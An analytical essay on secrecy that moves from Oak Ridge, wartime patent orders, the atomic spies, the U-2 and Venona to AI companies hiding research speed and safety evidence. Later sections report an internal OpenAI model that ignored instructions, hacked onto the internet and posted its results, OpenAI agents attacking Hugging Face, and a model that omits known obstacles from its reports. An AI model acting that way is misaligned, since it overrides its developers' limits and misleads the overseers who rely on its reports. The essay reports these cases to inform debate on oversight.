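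An officer told Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant unless they were told the physics. A colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. Once the engineers understood the danger, they learned to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman came back to check the plans but couldn't read the blueprints. He pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault they had missed.

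This is one man's recollection, told partly for laughs, and the plant had separated very little uranium-235 by then, so the danger was mostly in the future. But the story shows how compartmentalization lets errors survive. The people running the plant had not heard of slow neutrons, and those who understood neutrons had not seen the plant, so neither group could have found the mistake alone.

Feynman also thought secrecy made people work more slowly. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. Some of the gain came from other changes, because Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the work, and the group had started running several problems at once.

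One person can block information that a whole project needs, even without guards or fences. American scientists went two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons, the kind that works. The British had solved the problem and sent a report, but Ord recounts that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American program at the time, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of the results only after a physicist from the British project flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

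### Patents under secrecy orders

Anecdotes like these can't show how much secrecy slows invention in general. The best statistical evidence comes from American patents. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and it withheld the patent until it lifted the order. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

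Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, left out the Manhattan Project's patents and identified 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, so he could not simply compare secret patents with open ones. He instead relied on the orders' common end date, which meant that an order could last about five years on an application from 1940 but only months on one from 1945. He measured how secret patents differed from open ones of the same year and technical class, then checked whether the difference changed between the early and late years of the war. He also separately examined 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

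In the full sample, longer secrecy had no clear effect on whether later patents cited an invention, but Gross found an effect among inventors who were not contractors of the government's wartime research office. Relative to comparable open patents, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years after the original, and the gap later faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but not permanently.

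The research office's contractors showed no such effect. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers they trusted. This may have protected them, but having the government as a customer may have helped too.

When a large share of a firm's patents in a field were made secret, the firm was more likely to stop patenting in that field. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms and those without a research contract. Gross can't be sure whether the firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. At the chemical company Du Pont, new terms from secret patents were almost absent from the product catalogs of 1944 and 1946 but were as common as other new terms by 1949.

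The secrecy orders also worked as the government intended. New technical words from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945.

Unlike these firms, an AI company that hides a method can still use it and sell products made with it, so it avoids most of the losses the orders cause inventors. In both cases, outsiders lose much the same chance to build on the idea.

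### What closed AI laboratories lose

AI companies used to publish much more. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer design in a paper that every competitor could read. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategic, and had made approval to publish harder to get. In November 2026 OpenAI published its perplexity figures without the methods behind them, and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's report.

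Secrecy leads companies to duplicate each other's research. After OpenAI released o1 without its training method, several companies had to work out for themselves how to train a reasoning model. Companies probably duplicate failed experiments even more often, because a failure never appears in a product. If four companies each spend $500 million learning that the same idea doesn't work, three of them could have saved that money had the first published its result. The first company has little reason to publish, since it gains when its rivals waste their time. Some duplication is useful, though, because a result that two groups find separately is more likely to be right.

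Secrecy can also make it harder to hire and keep researchers. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a career killer. GCHQ's mathematicians had a similar problem when others became famous for public-key cryptography. But AI companies pay well and offer access to models nobody else has, so the effect may be small for the leading companies. Managers can also reduce it with little effort. The workmen who built Colossus had to take its importance on trust, so Flowers invited Newman and a senior officer in uniform to visit the workshop. Randell reports that the visit was good for both sides, because the visitors had not realized how hard the men were working.

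A company that publishes little about its safety tests gets less help finding its mistakes. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Publishing something isn't always enough, since one independent analyst read OpenAI's results for o1-preview and still couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk.

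In April 2025 OpenAI's tests also failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem. Users noticed the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A company that keeps a model internal has no public users to notice such problems. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but not when only their own staff use it.

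Rivals may also not believe a secretive company when it tells the truth. Iraq had this problem when it could not prove that its weapons were gone. An AI company that has always hidden its rate of progress would have similar trouble convincing a competitor that it had slowed down.

### AI workers who share selectively

A company could arguably avoid many of these problems by having AI do the research. An AI could read two teams' files and tell each team only what it needed. The company could then delete that copy of the AI, whereas a human engineer would remember what was in the files. An AI with access to the radar files could have told the anti-aircraft team to stop, and one that understood neutrons could have checked every room at Oak Ridge.

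The patent study offers some support, since the contractors who could share secrets with trusted suppliers showed no measurable loss of follow-on invention. Oak Ridge is less encouraging. The Army wanted to give the staff only the instructions they needed, and Feynman objected that people who don't understand a rule can't apply it when something unexpected happens. An AI worker could stay at the plant and handle unexpected events itself, but everyone's safety would then depend on what it noticed.

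Even a carefully limited message can give a secret away. A team that hears its project is pointless will guess that someone has found a better method, and may then find it too.

An AI worker that can read everything is also an attractive target. After the war Frederic de Hoffmann, who decided which Los Alamos documents to declassify, got tired of walking to the library, which had armed guards and a vault, so he had every document copied into nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened one by guessing that its combination was the first digits of the constant e, and the same combination opened the other eight. Someone who stole or manipulated an AI worker with access to every team would likewise get around all the barriers between the teams.

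The worker would also have to report accurately, and GPT-6.2 Astra tends to omit known obstacles. If a team sees another team's research only through a summary from such a model, it cannot tell what is missing.

Automated research also leaves fewer people able to notice that it has gone wrong. Suppose each person who sees a project has a 2% chance of spotting a particular error. If N people see it and judge independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

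1 − 0.98^N

With 500 people, someone is almost certain to notice a mistake, but with 50 the chance falls to 64%. If each person also has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret within a year, cutting the group from 500 to 50 reduces the chance of a leak that year from 39% to 5%. Companies can't easily reduce the risk of leaks without also making mistakes harder to catch, because the people who might leak a secret are also the people who might catch a mistake in it.

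AI reviewers can make up for some of the people secrecy excludes. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so they add far less than a thousand independent reviewers would. If the error is in the model's judgment, the copies may not help at all.

### What secrecy protects

The benefits of keeping Colossus secret clearly outweighed the drawbacks during the war. Tutte's method worked because five of Tunny's wheels either all moved together or all stood still. Copeland points out that letting those wheels move independently would have removed the weakness. If Germany had learned of the attack, it could have changed its machines and cut off one of Britain's best sources of intelligence. The secrecy was less effective against an ally, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, was sending decrypted Tunny messages to Moscow.

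Publishing can also help the wrong people start work. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published papers in March and April. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second paper and set up a nuclear project immediately after it. Silence might have delayed them, though probably not for long, because several physicists had quickly thought of the chain reaction.

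An AI company has similar reasons for caution. If it publishes a method that makes models much more capable, it can't stop people from using the method without safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that their models could soon help people without expertise make biological weapons. The fewer people who have such a model's weights, the fewer there are to bribe or hack. These reasons justify hiding the method and the weights, but not the danger. Transformer argues that a company that discovers such a capability should immediately tell biosecurity experts and the government so they can prepare.

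### Who pays

| Effect of secrecy | For the company | For others |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't copy its methods | It keeps its lead for longer | Rivals repeat the work |
| Researchers can't publish | It may have to pay more to keep staff | Universities have less to teach and build on |
| Outsiders can't check its safety claims | It avoids criticism but may miss faults | The public bears most of the harm from an accident |
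| Rivals can't see how fast it is moving | It can surprise them but can't easily prove restraint | Rivals may cut safety testing to keep up |
| Thieves find less to take | It protects its investment | Possible victims of misuse are safer |

A company that compares only its own gains and losses can therefore choose more secrecy than is good for everyone. Suppose secrecy gives it a longer lead worth $3 billion and costs it $1 billion in duplicated work and higher pay, for a net gain of $2 billion. If secrecy also adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of harm to other people, their expected loss is $5 billion, and the world is $3 billion worse off overall.

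Secrecy can also leave the world better off. If the same secrecy prevents a 2% chance of a theft that would do $500 billion of harm, it saves other people an expected $10 billion, and the world gains a net $7 billion. A company that thinks only of itself may then spend too little on protecting its models. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

The wartime atomic program shows that secrecy can harm the whole country that keeps it. Fewer than a dozen people discussed how to use the bomb. Wellerstein argues that the haste and secrecy left the United States without a coherent postwar policy on atomic energy, and with the false belief that its monopoly would last.

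Secrecy can even help some firms by hurting others. Gross found that the patent orders hurt large firms less, and suggests that companies already relying on secrecy might gain if the orders slowed their competitors. When every leading AI company stops publishing, each loses its rivals' papers but still has thousands of employees and enough chips to repeat the experiments. A university group or small company that depended on those papers doesn't have the staff or chips to do that.

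## Programs known to adversaries but hidden from citizens and legislatures

When a secret leaks to an adversary but not to the public at home, citizens suffer the harms of secrecy and get little of its protection. This happened with three American programs.

| Program | Soviet Union learned | President learned | Congress learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | From autumn 1941 | Roosevelt from the start, Truman fully on 25 April 1945 | A few leaders, from February 1944 | August 1945 |
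| U-2 flights over the Soviet Union | July 1956 | Eisenhower from the start | Four members, from early 1956 | May 1960 |
| Venona codebreaking | By about 1949 | Disputed for Truman | No early briefing known | July 1995 |

The Soviet Union learned of the first two programs almost four years before the American public did, and of the third about 46 years before. Secrecy does not always fail this way. Germany, for example, never learned of Colossus.

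### The atomic spies and Truman

Klaus Fuchs, a Communist physicist who had fled from Germany to Britain, began giving Soviet intelligence his work on the British bomb project in 1941. That autumn another source in London passed on the British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944. Two months later Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist already working there, offered to spy for the Soviets during a visit to New York.

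Both men gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Getting the design from two spies made Soviet officials more confident that the FBI had not planted it.

Harry Truman heard much less about the atomic bomb. In July 1943, a month after Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop asking about the Hanford plant, he wrote to a friend that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. He learned little more during his 82 days as vice president. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and that evening Stimson told the new president only that the country was developing an immensely powerful explosive. Stimson and General Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April. By then Igor Kurchatov was studying stolen information about the plutonium design. When Truman mentioned a powerful new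 weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in July, Stalin showed no surprise.

The Manhattan Project's leaders arguably worked harder at avoiding questions from politicians than at catching spies. Several agencies shared responsibility for counterintelligence, and the project needed physicists too badly to be selective. Most of the spies acted from political conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped them. Theodore Hall told the Soviets that their country should not have to face blackmail from others who had the bomb. An AI researcher who feared that one company or country would gain too much power might reason the same way.

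### The U-2

In early 1956 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told two senators about the U-2. At their suggestion he also told two members of the House, bringing the total to four of the 531 members of Congress. The CIA hoped that the aircraft flew too high for Soviet radar to track, but radar tracked the first flight over Soviet territory on 4 July. The Soviet government protested six days later, mistaking the plane for a twin-engine bomber. The US government replied that no American military aircraft had flown there, which was technically true because the CIA ran the flights.

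Nikita Khrushchev had his own reason to say little in public, because complaining would have revealed that he could not stop the flights. Both governments therefore kept much the same secret from their citizens for almost four years.

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials said a weather plane had strayed off course. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody, and the United States admitted that the plane had been spying. The cover story could not have fooled the Soviet government, which already had the pilot and the wreckage.

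The secrecy had some value to both sides, because Khrushchev could ignore flights that his public had not heard about. Once the flights became public, he demanded an apology, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed. But the secrecy also kept American voters from seeing the U-2 photographs that were part of the reason President Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap.

### Venona

From 1943, American codebreakers worked on telegrams between Moscow and Soviet officials abroad, a project later called Venona. Soviet clerks turned each message into digits with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad. Nobody can break such a message if the clerks use each page of the pad only once, but in 1942 the Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages.

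If two messages m₁ and m₂ use the same key k, subtracting one encrypted message from the other removes the key:

(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

Suppose the messages are 27 and 64 and the key is 81. The encrypted versions are 08 and 45. Subtracting 45 from 08 digit by digit, without borrowing, gives 63, as does subtracting 64 from 27 the same way. The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the codebook, which took years.

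In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. In 1949 other telegrams led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed. The telegrams also pointed to Hall, but he did not confess, and the government did not prosecute him because it would not reveal its evidence in court.

Moscow learned early about Venona, the American program to decrypt Soviet messages. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, was a Soviet agent and had probably reported it by 1948. Kim Philby, also a Soviet agent, got access in 1949 as British intelligence's representative in Washington. American officials identified Weisband as a suspect in 1950 but never charged him with espionage. They kept Venona officially secret until 1995, although a few books described parts of it in the 1980s.

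Whether Truman knew about Venona is disputed. An FBI memo of October 1949 records that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would take responsibility for telling the president if the material required it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded from this that nobody told Truman. But the memo does not record what Bradley did next, and at least one veteran of the codebreaking agency later said that Truman had heard about the work. The FBI also sent the White House reports on suspected spies without explaining how it had identified them, so Truman may have received some of Venona's conclusions without knowing that they came from Soviet telegrams. Not knowing the source would have made them harder to trust.

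### Moynihan's argument and the reply

Moynihan chaired a federal commission on government secrecy from 1995 to 1997, and its pressure helped open the Venona files. In *Secrecy* (1998), he describes secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Citizens can read ordinary regulations, but they usually can't see what secrecy keeps from them. He also argues that agencies treat secrets as property to hoard or trade with one another.

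Venona was Moynihan's main example. Americans argued for decades about whether the people accused of spying were guilty. Senator Joseph McCarthy made reckless accusations, and some of his opponents dismissed even well-founded ones. The decrypted Soviet telegrams could have settled several of these cases, and Moscow already knew the answers. Moynihan also blamed secrecy for American intelligence's overestimates of the Soviet economy, because outside economists could not check the classified work.

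Adversaries and citizens also learn about secret programs in different ways. Suppose knowing about a program is worth $50 to each of 100 million citizens. Together they value it at $5 billion, but no citizen acting alone would spend more than $50 to discover it. A hostile government that values the information at $500 million could spend all of that on spies and radar. Citizens depend on journalists, legislators or the program's own disclosures. Legislators can demand answers, but they have to know what to ask, and they may accept an assurance from someone they trust, as Truman did from Stimson.

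The reply to Moynihan is that an adversary may know about a program without knowing its details. Moscow could not take back the telegrams it had already sent or be sure which ones the Americans would read next. If the Americans had published the results, every remaining spy would have learned whether investigators had found them. Similarly, the Soviets could track a U-2 by radar without learning how good the plane's photographs were.

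This is a good defense of keeping Venona secret around 1950, though Philby's access weakens it. His warning helped another Soviet spy, Donald Maclean, escape to Moscow in 1951. By the 1970s the defense was much weaker, because the telegrams were about 30 years old and most of the spies named in them had died, retired or been exposed.

### What states could learn about AI companies

A state could use a dated list of internal test scores to estimate whether an AI company has doubled its research speed, without stealing a model. Such a list is small and easy to copy.

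AI Frontiers describes a five-level scale of security for AI models, developed by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. The lowest level protects against amateurs, while the highest has to resist a state operation with more than 1,000 people, who might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or infer a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo says that only the small groups working directly with the weights of the most advanced models would need the strictest rules. That makes the highest level more practical, but test scores could remain much less protected than the weights. At least 2,800 people at Anthropic could use its internal models this year, so a spy agency would have many potential recruits.

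The public evidence of actual break-ins is more limited:

- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. *The New York Times* reported this in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese technology companies. The jury found that he intended to benefit China's government, but the verdict does not show that the government received the files.
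- American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, but that does not require a break-in.

These cases show that outsiders and employees can get confidential material out of leading AI companies, but not that a state has stolen a leading model's weights or a company's records of its research speed. Many people in the field suspect that states can do both. The absence of a known theft is not very reassuring, because Fuchs spied for about eight years before anyone identified him.

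A more important difference from the 1940s is that Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about their unreleased models than any American official does. Government testers examine some models by agreement with the companies, and Anthropic privately warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it. But a company could hide a speedup by not mentioning it, and a foreign intelligence service that had penetrated the company might then know more about the speedup than the president does.

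The public may also learn late about dangerous behavior by internal models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and improved its safeguards before letting staff use it again. It did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics.

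### What current rules require

In the 1940s and 1950s, oversight mostly consisted of private conversations with a few senior members of Congress, who could not tell their colleagues. Several laws and voluntary arrangements now apply to AI companies, and some cover unreleased models.

| Measure | Does it reach internal models? | Does it require a company to report its research speed? | In force in early December 2026? |
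|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through reports on risks from internal use | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same words | No, but regulators could add this | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, to some extent | No | Signed but not in force in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Partly, mainly for models heading to market | No, but the code asks for some forecasts | Yes |
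| White House Accord | Depends on what the company shows its auditor | Depends on the auditor's task | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | They can study it if the company agrees | Voluntary; begun at Anthropic, announced by OpenAI |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report on those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An early version of the bill would have made the reports public, but according to Transformer, companies opposed this and the legislature dropped it. Citizens can therefore see a company's published safety framework but not these reports. The law sets no minimum standard for the reports, and a single science adviser is responsible for reviewing them. The adviser can alert the attorney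 general to anything alarming, but even the governor can't order the company to change what it is doing.

The incident-reporting rules also have gaps. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would apparently not have been reportable under any of the three state laws.

New York's law could eventually go further, because the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations. In principle, the department could specify what companies must report, including how fast their internal models are improving. The Illinois law will require outside audits, but auditors will check only whether a company is following its own safety plan, even if that plan is poor.

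In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model kept inside an American company may escape many of them. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, asks companies to assess risks during development as well, and to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk level their models have reached so far. An unusually early estimate would give the regulator a hint of how fast the company is progressing.

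The White House Accord commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning that the public could be in danger if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them, and Zvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has announced at least some form of the arrangement. They come closest to solving the problem of a hidden rate, because they can see models as soon as employees use them. They would also be more likely than a visitor to notice if a company stopped sharing its newest model with most of its staff. But the company can still limit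 what they publish or ask them to leave.

Amodei wants Congress to make several of these steps compulsory. His proposals would extend risk assessments to internal training and use, require embedded evaluators, and have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models. Authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards improved. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents the list as a minimum. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think these measures would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI altogether, though neither that ban nor Amodei's proposals have become law yet.

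### Who should see the evidence METR saw

METR's report on Anthropic is the best available test of how outside evaluation works when a company considers the evidence sensitive. According to ETV Bharat, METR wrote that Anthropic's cuts mean the public has to rely on METR's judgment "more than we consider ideal".

Earlier evaluations needed fewer cuts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed the complete version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and published its opinion on the company's cuts. For Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version,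 a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

This arrangement works well when the missing passages are minor, because readers can still follow most of the argument. It worked less well in November, when METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing their contents. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR could then tell whether another team would have reached the same conclusion.

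Anthropic has a better case for hiding its methods than for hiding its rate of progress. A foreign intelligence service would also want the methods most, so extra secrecy could do the most good there.

In an earlier note summarized by PulseAugur, METR suggests sharing different information with different groups, such as government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak commercial secrets or discourage companies from looking for risks.

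Sharing a secret with government reviewers adds less risk of a leak when many people already know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 2,800 employees know roughly how fast the company is progressing, the chance of a leak that year is about 94%, and adding 20 reviewers barely changes it. If only 100 people know a training method, adding 20 reviewers raises the chance from 9.5% to 11.3%. It therefore makes sense to tell officials the company's rate of progress routinely, but its methods only when they need them to judge a particular danger.

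The company could sensibly publish the rate and its margin of error, give the underlying scores to a government body and a second evaluation team, and let very few outsiders see the methods. The second team matters because METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence. If that team independently reached a similar estimate, the public would have better reason to trust the figure without seeing the data.

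The people who receive the evidence also need some power to act on it. California's adviser can read a company's report but cannot force changes, and the four members of Congress who knew about the U-2 could not openly challenge the cover story. METR was at least free to say publicly that evidence was missing and that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Officials who receive confidential data from AI companies should be at least as free to tell the public when a company's account is misleading.
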